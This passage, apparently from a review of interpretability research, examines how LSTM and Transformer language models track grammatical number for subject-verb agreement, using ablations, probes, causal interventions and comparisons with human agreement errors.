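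In all seven tasks, the subject is the first noun, so a network that stored the first noun's number until the main verb would pass them all. Kuncoro and colleagues had already found that LSTMs rely partly on the first noun. Sentences like "In most houses the key to the cabinets is" would test whether the number units track the subject or just the first noun. If they store the number of "houses" and never replace it with that of "key", they are using a positional shortcut, with a complex mechanism for discarding the number afterwards. The drop from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent on the Wikipedia set doesn't resolve this, since it averages over sentences where the subject is the first noun and sentences where it isn't.

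Removing the singular unit lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences by less than 10 points, compared with nearly 19 for the plural unit. Lakretz's group takes this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, which reveal effects that are hard to see in a varied corpus. But it could also mean that the singular unit contributes little to agreement in ordinary text.

*Analysing Neural Language Models* suggests why. It separates the contribution of the words from that of the network's built-in constants, which the network adds at every step regardless of the input. With the constants alone, the network chose the singular verb in nearly 99 per cent of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and in every sentence like "the boys near the car". Because of this default, a network that has lost its singular unit will still choose the correct verb for most singular subjects. The unit matters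 mainly when there is a plural attractor. Word frequency does not explain the default, because the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common as the singular forms in the training text.

### Zero and other replacement values

Ablation can mislead even when the result is clear. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, researchers disabled the transistors of a simulated processor one at a time and checked whether it could still start three old video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. The evidence for units 776 and 988 is better, because their gates, stored values and output weights all fit the role that the ablations suggest. For the syntax units other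 than 1150, there is little evidence beyond the regression and the group ablation.

Setting a unit's activity to zero can also cause a problem. The activity might never be near zero in normal use, so the network may fail because it is in a state that never occurred in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends two alternatives that keep a network closer to its usual states. Mean ablation replaces a unit's activity with its average over many sentences. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activity on a different sentence. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the best constant to use as the replacement.

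It is hard to predict how much difference it makes to set a unit to zero rather than to its average activation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero did less damage to image-recognition networks. In most of the Transformers tested in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the two methods gave closely correlated results.

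Two other groups found the same two units in this LSTM without setting anything to zero. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, started from a number-neutral subject, halfway between the network's representations of "boy" and "boys". They measured how much moving from this midpoint to the real word changed the choice of verb, and which routes through the network carried the change. Of the 650 routes through the second layer's cell states, those through units 776 and 988 consistently carried the most.

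Contrary to the 2019 account, Lu and colleagues found that both units matter for both numbers, and that both also matter in short sentences like "the boy greets". They suggest that zero may not be the network's neutral value for number. The two sets of results may still be compatible. A plural unit that stays near zero after "boy" still provides information, because it would have been strongly negative after "boys". In short sentences, a unit can contribute a lot without being necessary, because ten short-range units serve as a backup. The influence method measures how much the unit contributes, while ablation tests whether the network still gets agreement right without it.

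De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, tackled another limit of the 2019 method, which tested units only one at a time. Trying every combination of up to four units would take more than 10¹² tests. They instead trained a procedure to find a small set of units, and values for them, that would make the network prefer the wrong verb form. It replaces the network's activity h with

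ĥ = (1 − m) ∘ h + m ∘ b

where m is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for all others, and b holds the new values. Changing about three units at every word reversed the network's choice in more than 99 per cent of sentences. Over 25 runs, the procedure picked unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44 per cent of runs. It also picked units 79 and 498 every time, which single ablations had missed. Both are in the first layer.

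When De Cao and colleagues allowed changes only at the subject, the procedure selected about five units, all from the first layer, and reversed 88.8 per cent of the model's choices of verb form. They suggest that these units start the memory that other parts of the network then maintain. The agreement circuit is somewhat larger than two number units and a syntax unit, though still a tiny part of the network.

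In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured how long earlier text affects each second-layer unit in the same network. They gave the network identical passages from *Anna Karenina* after different openings and measured how many words it took for each unit's activity to become the same. Unit 1150 took about seven words and ranked 64th of 635 units. The two number units took only about three words and ranked 129th. These "long-range" units may have taken so few words because the shared passages followed a comma and "and", so many of the passages probably began with a new subject, which would reset the number units. Earlier text affected dozens of other units for longer, and nobody had studied what most of them do.

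### Replications in other networks

These results come from one trained network, and number tracking might be distributed differently across the units of another. Lakretz and colleagues report in a footnote that they replicated their key findings in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings, but they give no figures.

In a follow-up on Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined the Italian model from Gulordava's group and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting points. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units. It stored the subject's number, kept its forget gate open and blocked input from the attractor.

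In 7 of those 19 networks, however, the top unit stored both numbers, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. Ablating a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks, although it had in English. In the model from Gulordava's group, ablating the top unit lowered accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor from 94 to 75 per cent. The researchers had to ablate two units on average, and never more than three, to reduce accuracy to chance. When they ablated more, the networks chose the singular most of the time, which fits the singular default in English. Because so few units were available, the researchers expected such networks to fail when a sentence requires them to keep track of two distant subjects at once.

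A few units also carry grammatical gender. In the Italian networks, ablating three units reduced accuracy on gender agreement across an attractor to near chance. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia and found one to five critical units in each. Ablating them harmed agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones, so masculine seems to be the default, as singular is for number.

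The replications provide much less evidence about syntax units. The Italian study did not look for them because it lacked suitable materials. Sukumaran and colleagues describe one in the French network they examined most closely, but list none for six of the other seven. Those networks may spread control of their gates over several units, so no single ablation reveals it. LSTMs trained on text thus regularly develop small sets of long-range number or gender units, while a single controller like unit 1150 may be peculiar to a few networks.

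## Number information in other networks: probes and interventions

The evidence for the roles of units 776, 988 and 1150 comes mainly from ablations and weights in a single LSTM. Other researchers have looked for number information with different methods, first in LSTMs and later in Transformers. An LSTM trained directly on agreement had units with similar roles. In Transformers, estimates of how much of the network is involved range from 18 neurons and one attention head to most of the network, depending on the model and on what the researchers measured.

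### Unit plots from the 2016 network

Linzen and colleagues plotted the activity of all 50 units in their number prediction network as it processed constructed sentence openings like "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". They averaged the activity over ten openings with the same pattern of singular and plural nouns.

Unit 1 had a particularly clear pattern. In the openings with "of", it kept the number of "toys" to the end. In those with "that", it reset at "that" and then took on the number of "boy". So it cannot have been following only the nouns.

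The plots also suggest why the network failed on the longer opening "The houses that the man from the office across the street":

| Unit | Activity during the longer openings |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps track of whether the sentence is still inside the relative clause |
| 1 | Resets at "that", but gradually loses the effect |
| 27 | Follows the number of the most recent noun |
| 46 | Keeps the number of the main subject, "houses" |

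Unit 46 resembles the long-range number units of the 2019 study, unit 27 the short-range ones, and unit 0 a syntax unit. But Linzen's group chose these units by eye and did not ablate them. Because the network learned from labelled examples, the plots also do not show that next-word prediction produces such units.

Unit 0 still registered the relative clause when the network's verb agreed with the wrong subject. So a network can make this error even when it encodes relevant information.

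### Diagnostic classifiers at each component and word

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied the English LSTM in which Lakretz's group later found the number units. They recorded the values of the output hₜ, the cell state Cₜ and the three gates in each of its two layers. They then trained a diagnostic classifier on each of these ten components to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. The training values came from every word in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb.

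They tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the LSTM had chosen the right verb form and sentences where it had chosen the wrong one. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy over all the words:

| Component | First layer, LSTM right | First layer, LSTM wrong | Second layer, LSTM right | Second layer, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Cell state | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
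| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

Number was easiest to read in the second layer, especially in its cell state and output. This layer contains units 776 and 988. The gates also carried information about number, which fits the later finding that each number unit's input gate opens for only one kind of subject.

To find out when the LSTM's number information goes wrong, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it at all the others. In their sentences, the attractor and the verb came three and six words after the subject. The classifier trained at the subject worked poorly at later words, but classifiers trained at the words between the subject and the verb worked at one another's positions. The LSTM therefore seems to encode number differently at the subject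 than at the words that follow it. The short-range units could explain this, because a classifier trained at the subject would rely partly on them, and they switch at the next noun.

In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers were less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Accuracy below chance suggests that the classifiers were detecting the attractor's number, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe the number information as gone by then.

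This differs from the informal observation by Lakretz's group that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the LSTM predicted the wrong verb form. The test sentences may explain the difference. Lakretz's templates used a short list of nouns with obvious plurals, such as "boys". Wikipedia has harder cases, such as "Rabaul-based Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks", which the 2016 network got wrong. "Aircraft" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so the network may never have had a clear number to store. The classifiers also pooled 650 units, so two correct units could be outweighed by many that had switched to the attractor's number.

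### Readable information and used information

A classifier can read number from a network's activity even if the network does not use that information to choose a verb. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the classifier does.

A classifier may find spurious codes because a network's activity retains much information about the words it has read, and a powerful enough classifier could compute the number from those words. Many researchers therefore prefer linear classifiers, which can only add up weighted activities. But even a linear classifier might detect a copy of the number that does not affect the network's choice of verb.

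*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on two-layer Transformers trained on template sentences with attractors. Classifiers could read the sentence's hierarchical structure from the models' activity, but the models did not need that information to choose the right verb. They relied instead on the attention link through which the verb's position receives information from the subject. Blocking this link in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent in three training runs. In a fourth run, some information also passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

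Testing for use therefore requires an intervention, which means changing the activity and observing whether the choice of verb changes too.

### Correcting the LSTM in the middle of a sentence

Giulianelli and colleagues turned their classifiers into such a test. They ran the LSTM on the English original and nonce sentences of Gulordava's group and paused it after the subject. At that point they applied classifiers to the output and cell state of both layers, measured each classifier's error E against the correct number, and moved the activity a little in the direction that reduced the error:

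h′ = h − η ∂E/∂h

The step size η was 0.5, and the same rule applied to the cell state. Suppose a classifier computes the probability of a plural as p = σ(w·h + b) and uses the standard logarithmic error. The rule then becomes

h′ = h + η (y − p) w

where y is 1 for a plural and 0 for a singular. If the subject is plural but p is only 0.3, and the squared length of w is 4 (both invented), the classifier's score rises by 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.4 and p rises to about 0.63. If p is already 0.95, the score rises by only 0.1. The correction is thus largest where the number was most wrong.

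After the correction, the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonce ones. The starting figures are slightly below the published 81.0 and 74.1, perhaps because those were averages over five networks. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the uncorrected LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, "suggests" was about twice as probable as "suggest", while the probabilities of the words in between hardly changed.

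The correction also persisted. In some components, the classifiers' accuracy rose even more at later words than at the subject. The gates changed too, although the researchers had not adjusted them directly. This is good evidence that the LSTM uses the number information the classifiers detected.

The method cannot repair a language model in ordinary use, because it requires the correct number in advance. It also removed only about a third of the errors on original sentences and a sixth on nonce sentences. The remaining errors may arise after the subject, or one small step may be too weak to prevent them.

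### Evidence for a plural and a default for the singular

*Analysing Neural Language Models* approaches the same LSTM from another direction, by calculating how much of a verb's score comes from the subject. The method, contextual decomposition, splits each output and cell state into a part β that comes from a chosen phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. The scores of the possible next words are then

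z = Dβ + Dγ + b

where D contains the output weights and b the output layer's constants.

The split is difficult because the gates apply a nonlinear function to a sum of several terms. The method adds the terms in every possible order and averages each term's contribution over all the orders. For tanh(1 + 1), which is about 0.96, the term added first contributes 0.76 and the second contributes 0.20. Each term comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.48.

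Jumelet's group then let the network choose a verb using only the contribution of the subject. They repeated this without the contribution's interactions with the gates' built-in constants:

| Words before the verb | Full network | Subject only | Subject only, without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | 93.0% | 72.7% |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 90.3% | 60.5% |
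| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 100% | 99.8% |

For plural subjects, the subject alone was enough to predict the correct verb, and ignoring the other words eliminated the errors caused by "car". For singular subjects, the result depended heavily on the constants. With "the boy near the car", accuracy fell when the network used only the subject, so some of the support for the correct verb had come from elsewhere. This fits the LSTM's default of predicting a singular verb unless it has evidence of a plural subject. The same network also treats "he" as the default pronoun and needs clear evidence of a female referent to prefer "she".

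The size of the default depends on how the method divides the credit. An earlier version always added the constants first, which would credit a constant with 0.76 instead of 0.48 in the tanh example. In that version, the subject without the constants produced the correct verb in only 14.3 per cent of sentences like "the boy near the cars", compared with 60.5 per cent in the table. The default is singular in both versions.

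### Neurons in GPT-2 and related models

Unlike an LSTM, a Transformer keeps a separate set of values for every word position. Its attention heads copy information between positions, and its neurons process each position separately. The grammatical number of "keys" can therefore stay at the position of "keys" until a head retrieves it at the verb. The model doesn't need a gate to keep "cabinet" from overwriting that information, but the head has to retrieve number from "keys" rather than "cabinet".

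Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, tested neurons in five sizes of GPT-2 and in two other Transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They extended the templates of Lakretz's group with relative clauses. Instead of setting a neuron to zero, they gave it the value it would have had if the subject had had the other number, and measured the change in the ratio

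y = P(incorrect form) / P(correct form)

The ratio y is the probability of the incorrect verb form divided by that of the correct form. A neuron's effect was y after the change divided by y before it, minus 1. For example, if y rises from 1/20 to 1/10, the effect is 1.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects followed one of two patterns. When the subject was next to the verb, the effects grew steadily towards the upper layers. When even one adverb separated the subject from the verb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper middle layers, then disappeared near the top. Finlayson and colleagues compare these patterns with the short-range and long-range units of the LSTM. The resemblance is loose, because the Transformer patterns describe whole layers, whereas the LSTM units differ in which noun they encode.

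Agreement across a relative clause, which the LSTM ablations did not test, followed the same pattern as agreement across a prepositional phrase. In XLNet, which is trained on many different word orders, all constructions had similar patterns. The effects were more spread out in larger versions of GPT-2, so dependence on a few crucial units may be partly a feature of small networks.

GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that plural verbs may be GPT-2's default and cite the LSTM work in support, but the default in that work was singular.

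### A number code in a few directions of BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for number in directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so the encoding of number can be simple even if it involves every unit. BERT's activity at each position is a list of 768 values. Hao and Linzen trained a linear classifier on this activity to separate singular from plural subjects and took its weights as the first direction. They then removed that direction from the activity and trained another classifier on what remained, repeating the process until they had eight directions, b₁ to b₈.

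They then changed the activity h along those directions:

h̃ = h − α (λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

Each λ measures how far h extends in one direction. Setting α to 1 erases the number information, and setting it to 2 flips the sign of each λ, which should make the model process a singular subject as plural.

The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". Before the intervention, BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7 per cent of them. After an intervention at every position in the eighth of its 12 layers, it chose the incorrect verb in 84.6 per cent. If the intervention had only erased the number, BERT would have chosen the incorrect verb about half the time, so the intervention evidently reversed the number.

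When the subject was the only word that showed its number, changing the activity at the subject's position in the lower layers reversed nearly every choice. When the relative clause contained a verb that agreed with the subject, as in "The author that admires the teachers", changing the activity there alone had no effect, because BERT had copied the number to several positions. In the top layer, the number was at the verb's position. Lasri and colleagues likewise found that BERT relies on a linear code. In their analysis, nouns and verbs use separate codes, and number passes from one to the other between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words.

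The main figures come from α = 5, which turns each λ into −4λ and so pushes the activity four times as far to the opposite side as a natural plural would. Smaller values of α gave weaker effects of the same kind. The directions were quite specific to number. Shifting the representations of other words, such as prepositions, along these directions did not affect BERT's predictions for those words, while shifting them along eight random directions multiplied perplexity by more than 50.

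The results were similar in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The evidence that they recur across training runs is therefore stronger than it is for any single syntax unit in LSTMs. However, all the sentences were in English.

### Shared units across constructions and languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied Finlayson's method to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They also changed increasingly large groups of neurons, starting with those with the largest individual effects. For simple English agreement, the combined effect peaked at 5.8 per cent of the neurons in BERT, 16.5 per cent in the multilingual model XGLM and 25 per cent in GPT-2. For agreement across a relative clause in XGLM, the effect kept growing with almost every added group, so the information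 seems to involve most of the network.

These percentages are far higher than two units in 1,300 because Mueller's group counted every neuron that contributed to the effect, while the LSTM ablations identified only units that the network needed. Mueller's measure would also count more of the LSTM's units, since its short-range units contribute to the choice of verb.

Within one language, different agreement constructions shared many of their most important neurons, while different languages shared fewer. The overlap between languages was above chance in XGLM, but Mueller and colleagues found little of it in multilingual BERT.

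*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* covers newer models and more kinds of grammar, using seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights and the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. For each set, it selects the 1 per cent of units whose activity at the end of the sentence differs most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions, which is about 870 units in Gemma 3 4B. Two halves of the same set yield largely the same units, with overlaps of 63 to 95 per cent.

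To test whether the models used these units, the researchers set them to zero and tested the models on held-out sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma but only 0.8 in the DeepSeek model. In the LSTM, removing unit 776 alone lowered accuracy by 44 points on "the boys near the car". The selection method may explain part of the difference, because it finds units that respond after a sentence has become ungrammatical, and these may not be the units that store the subject's number before the verb.

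Sets of pairs that test subject–verb agreement shared 40 per cent of their selected units on average. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the boys are" and "these boys", shared 15 to 23 per cent, and agreement shared only 6 to 8 per cent with other areas of grammar. However, units selected using grammatical sentences with odd nouns or verbs overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, so some of the overlap between kinds of agreement could reflect a general response to odd sentences.

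In Gemma, agreement units overlapped by about 10 per cent between Russian and English and 2 per cent between Chinese and English. In a comparison of 57 languages on subject–verb agreement alone, languages with similar grammars shared more units. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72 per cent of their units, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none.

The 2025 study's ablations verified, for each set of sentence pairs, that its units directly affect behaviour, so the objection in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) that the study did not verify this is too strong. But the researchers in the 2025 study did not ablate the shared units on their own, so the claim that different kinds of agreement depend on the same mechanism still rests on overlap between units. They describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

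### How an agreement circuit changes during training

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked agreement in Pythia models, a family of Transformers with published copies from many stages of training. They studied one model with a billion weights and ten training runs of a model with 410 million. The main test used pairs like "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", and a model had to get both right.

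Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models almost always chose the singular. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent, which had fallen to 91.7 per cent by the final step. Nearly all the learning therefore happened in the first 2 per cent of training.

The circuit, the set of components that together produce the correct verb, continued to change. Yao and colleagues measured a circuit's importance with the agreement gap G, the average difference in log probability between the verb form that fits a sentence and the one that does not. If G is the normal gap, the two measures are

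necessity = (G − G with average activity) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with swapped activity) / (G − G of the opposite sentence)

To test whether the circuit was necessary, the researchers replaced its activity with its average. To test whether it was sufficient, they replaced its activity with that from the sentence whose subject had the other number. They calculated every gap by treating the verb form that fits the first sentence as correct, so the gap for the sentence with the other number is negative.

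In most runs, the number of neurons needed at the subject's position fell after the models had learned agreement, and levelled off about halfway through training. The decline was not always smooth. In the billion-weight model, the smallest set that was at least 50 per cent necessary and sufficient had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the count also rebounded sharply when training briefly became unstable. The attention heads that carried number information to the verb changed too. In the billion-weight model, two heads in the last layer carried most of it at first, but by step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer did.

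Yao and colleagues then reduced the final circuit of the billion-weight model to 18 neurons and that one head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns but respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. The head carries the information to the verb's position, mostly along a single direction. The other eight neurons act there, some raising the score of the correct verb form and some lowering it.

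For the sentences used to find the circuit, G was 3.48. It fell to 0.76 with average activity and to −2.29 with swapped activity, which gives a necessity of 78 per cent and a sufficiency of 83 per cent. The circuit worked about as well on other constructions:

| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause before the verb | 86% | 89% |
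| Object relative clause before the verb | 76% | 80% |
| Subject next to the verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is the closest Transformer counterpart to the LSTM's number units, and it covers the object relative clauses on which LSTMs do worst. The plural neurons also resemble the LSTM's default, in which only a plural needs evidence.

Yao's group selected some of the 18 neurons by hand and left out the first layer's neurons at the subject, because removing them disrupted the whole model. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb. The group built it for only one English model, and the most important heads differed between training runs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà, whom they cite, found a head in Gemma 2B that carries number in both English and Spanish.

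The Pythia circuit also lacks an equivalent of unit 1150. It explains how number gets from "keys" to the verb, but not how the head selects "keys" instead of "cabinet". The subject is the first noun in all four templates, as in the LSTM ablation tests, so the head may simply select the first noun. BERT may have the structural information needed to tell the subject from other nouns. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that classifiers can read the structure of phrases from BERT's lower layers and the structure of the whole clause from higher ones. It also reports that the layer at which the clause structure appears is related to success on agreement. However, the smaller BERT model failed on only 16 of the 1,000 agreement items, and the study did not test whether changing the structural information changes the verb.

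## Nested clauses and human agreement errors

To tell whether a network and a person work in the same way, researchers need to compare their errors as well as their correct answers, because different methods fail on different sentences. If the two make errors on different sentences, their methods must differ somewhere. Errors on the same sentences are weaker evidence that the methods are similar, because two unlike mechanisms can have the same weak point.

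Gulordava et al. and Marvin and Linzen tested people mainly to find out how accurate a model could be expected to be. Other researchers have run networks on sentences from experiments on human agreement errors to compare the networks' errors with people's in detail.

### Attractors in phrases and in clauses

*Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) starts from Bock and Cutting's 1992 finding that speakers made somewhat more agreement errors after "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" than after "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers". This was surprising because a relative clause is more complex than a prepositional phrase. Psychologists took it as evidence that people use hierarchical structure, and that the extra structure around the clause reduces interference from the nouns inside it.

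Linzen and Leonard gave Bock and Cutting's sentence openings to 384 English speakers online, who continued each one with "is" or "are". A third saw the words appear at a fixed rate, a third revealed the words at their own pace, and a third had unlimited time. The pattern of errors was much the same in all three groups, although the researchers had thought that people under time pressure might fall back on shortcuts like those of a network. A plural attractor after a singular subject caused more errors than a singular attractor after a plural subject. With singular subjects and plural attractors, people made more errors after prepositional phrases than after relative clauses. This difference was modest, and when the analysis included plural subjects, it was significant only in the self-paced group.

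The networks were 20 LSTMs with 50 units and 20 with 1,000, all trained directly to predict a verb's number. Like people, they made more errors when there was an attractor, and more with plural attractors than with singular ones. But they made far more errors after relative clauses than after prepositional phrases, which is the opposite of the human pattern. In their worst condition, the small networks got 30 per cent of items wrong and the large ones 24 per cent. After prepositional phrases, they made fewer errors than people.

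A second experiment used openings with two nouns after the subject, such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". People made more errors when "worms" was plural, but making "trees" plural had no significant effect, whether "worms" was singular or plural. The networks also made few errors when only "trees" was plural and more when only "worms" was, but they made the most when both were plural.

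This partial match was misleading. Earlier human experiments had suggested that the noun closer to the subject interferes more. To test whether this held for the networks, Linzen and Leonard reversed the order, as in "the bird near the trees that eats the worms". The networks' error rate more than doubled, but "trees" still had no effect, although it was now the closer noun. "Worms" caused the errors because it was inside a relative clause and, in the reversed version, right before the verb.

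Linzen and Leonard traced these errors to a shortcut in which the network expects relative clauses to be short. They tested this with three openings:

- The lion that the tigers ate
- The lion that the hungry tigers ate
- The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate

A present-tense verb should be plural before "ate", to agree with "tigers", and singular after it, to agree with "lion". As the clause got longer, the networks made fewer errors on the main verb but more on the verb inside the clause, where they increasingly predicted the number of "lion" even though "tigers" came immediately before the verb. They seem to have used the clause's length as a partial cue that it had ended. This would also explain the 2016 network's error on "The houses that the man from the office across the street".

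### Six attraction effects in language models

Those LSTMs had learned agreement from labelled verbs, whereas people learn it along with the rest of the language. Arehalli and Linzen therefore used language models in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (2024). They trained five LSTMs, the same size as those Gulordava's group had used, on 80 million words of Wikipedia and about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tested the smallest version of GPT-2.

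To compare a model with speakers, who produce one verb at a time, they converted the model's probabilities into a rate of plural verbs:

rate of "are" = P(are) / (P(is) + P(are))

If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.03 and "are" 0.01 after "the key to the cabinets" (invented figures), its error rate on this item is 25 per cent. The usual accuracy score would count the item as correct. For reading-time experiments, the researchers used surprisal, −log₂ P(word), which rises roughly in line with the time people spend reading a word.

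They simulated six experiments. The first yields two effects, so the table has seven rows:

| Effect in people | LSTM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Yes | Yes |
| "The tape from the singers" causes more errors than "the tape that promoted the singers" | No difference | No difference |
| In "the threat to the president of the company", a plural "presidents" interferes more than a plural "companies" | Opposite | Yes |
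| "The boy or the girls" leads to more plural verbs than "the boys or the girl" | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker |
| "The gang on the motorcycles" leads to more plural verbs than "the gang near the motorcycles" | No difference | No difference |
| "Girls" interferes more in "the waitress who sat near the girls" than in "the waitress who sat the girls" | No difference | Yes |
| In "the musicians who the reviewer praise", "musicians" makes the wrong verb easier to read, but it does not make the right verb harder | Partly | No overall effect |

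The third row is the most direct test of structure. "Companies" is next to the verb, but "presidents" is closer to it in the sentence's tree, because "of the company" is part of the phrase that "president" heads. People are more sensitive to closeness in the tree, while the LSTMs are more sensitive to closeness in word order. In the fifth row, "on" suggests that each member of the gang has a motorcycle, which makes people think of several individuals. Arehalli and Linzen suspect that a model trained only on text at this scale cannot represent such a scene.

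The partial success in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. With "musicians", the LSTMs' surprisal was much lower for the wrong verb and slightly higher for the right verb. Arehalli and Linzen infer that some of the errors arise when the network scores the possible verbs rather than when it stores the subject's number. But a simple loss of certainty can produce the same asymmetry, because surprisal is logarithmic. Suppose an attractor lowers the probability of the right form from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises that of the wrong form from 0.1 to 0.2. The surprisal of the right form rises by only 0.17 bits, while that of the wrong form falls by 1 bit.

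The LSTMs also made far more errors overall than people did. In the first experiment, people made errors on fewer than 15 per cent of items in every condition, while the LSTMs' error rates often exceeded 50 per cent when there was an attractor. GPT-2's error rates ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 per cent. Its greater accuracy made it more like people in some experiments and less like them in others. Training the LSTMs on detailed grammatical tags as well had mixed results. For example, it strengthened the effect of word order in "the boy or the girls" but did not make the LSTMs more sensitive to closeness in the syntax tree.

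The contrast between prepositional phrases and relative clauses depends on the training text. LSTMs trained only on the million words of newspaper text made more errors after relative clauses, like the supervised networks of 2018, while those trained on Wikipedia showed no difference. *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (Wilson, Zhou and Frank, 2023) reports that an earlier paper by Arehalli and Linzen (2020) found the human pattern in LSTMs trained on Wikipedia. This contrast is therefore a poor basis for general claims about how LSTMs differ from people. The preference for nearby attractors is better supported because it appeared in both papers and with every training corpus.

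### Larger models and human-like errors

A larger model might make fewer errors, and make them in places closer to where people make them. Wilson, Zhou and Frank tested this with 32 versions of T5, a Transformer that processes the whole input before it generates any output. They trained each model further to turn past-tense sentences into the present tense, as in "The professor liked the dean" to "The professor likes the dean". English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" do not show number, so the model has to determine the new verb's number from the subject. The training examples had no nouns between subject and verb.

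Nineteen of the models had between 16 and 364 million weights, and the larger ones made fewer errors, especially with singular subjects. The other 13 had 63 million weights each and differed in their original training text. More text generally reduced errors, but for models trained on speech to children or on Simple English Wikipedia, it increased errors on some singular subjects followed by plural attractors.

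The errors did not become more human-like. Most models made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, but only two made significantly more errors with attractors in prepositional phrases than in relative clauses, and four made significantly fewer. All 32 models made more errors when a single attractor was next to the verb than when it was closer to it in the syntax tree, and the difference was significant in 30.

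The test sentences were not ideal for this last comparison because they were ambiguous. In "the student near the deans by the professor", the final phrase could describe either the student or the deans, which changes how close "professor" is to the verb in the tree. Wilson and colleagues report that a preliminary test on the original, less ambiguous human materials gave essentially the same result. GPT-2 did show the human preference on those materials with only 124 million weights, so size cannot explain the difference between it and the T5 models. The models also differ in training text, reading direction and task.

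### Errors during training

A trained network's human-like errors may be left over from simpler rules it followed earlier in training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, looked for such rules in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten training runs of each size. They scored the models at many points in training, separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns, such as singular then plural in "the athlete near the bikes knows".

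The average accuracy mostly rose smoothly, but the separate scores showed three phases:

1. The models chose whichever verb form was more frequent. They almost always preferred "is" to "are", but for other verbs they preferred the plural, such as "admire" over "admires".
2. After roughly 128 to 512 training steps, their choices began to follow the word just before the verb. For "is" and "are", accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects followed by nothing or by another plural noun. On singular subjects followed by a plural noun, it fell.
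3. Accuracy then improved on all combinations.

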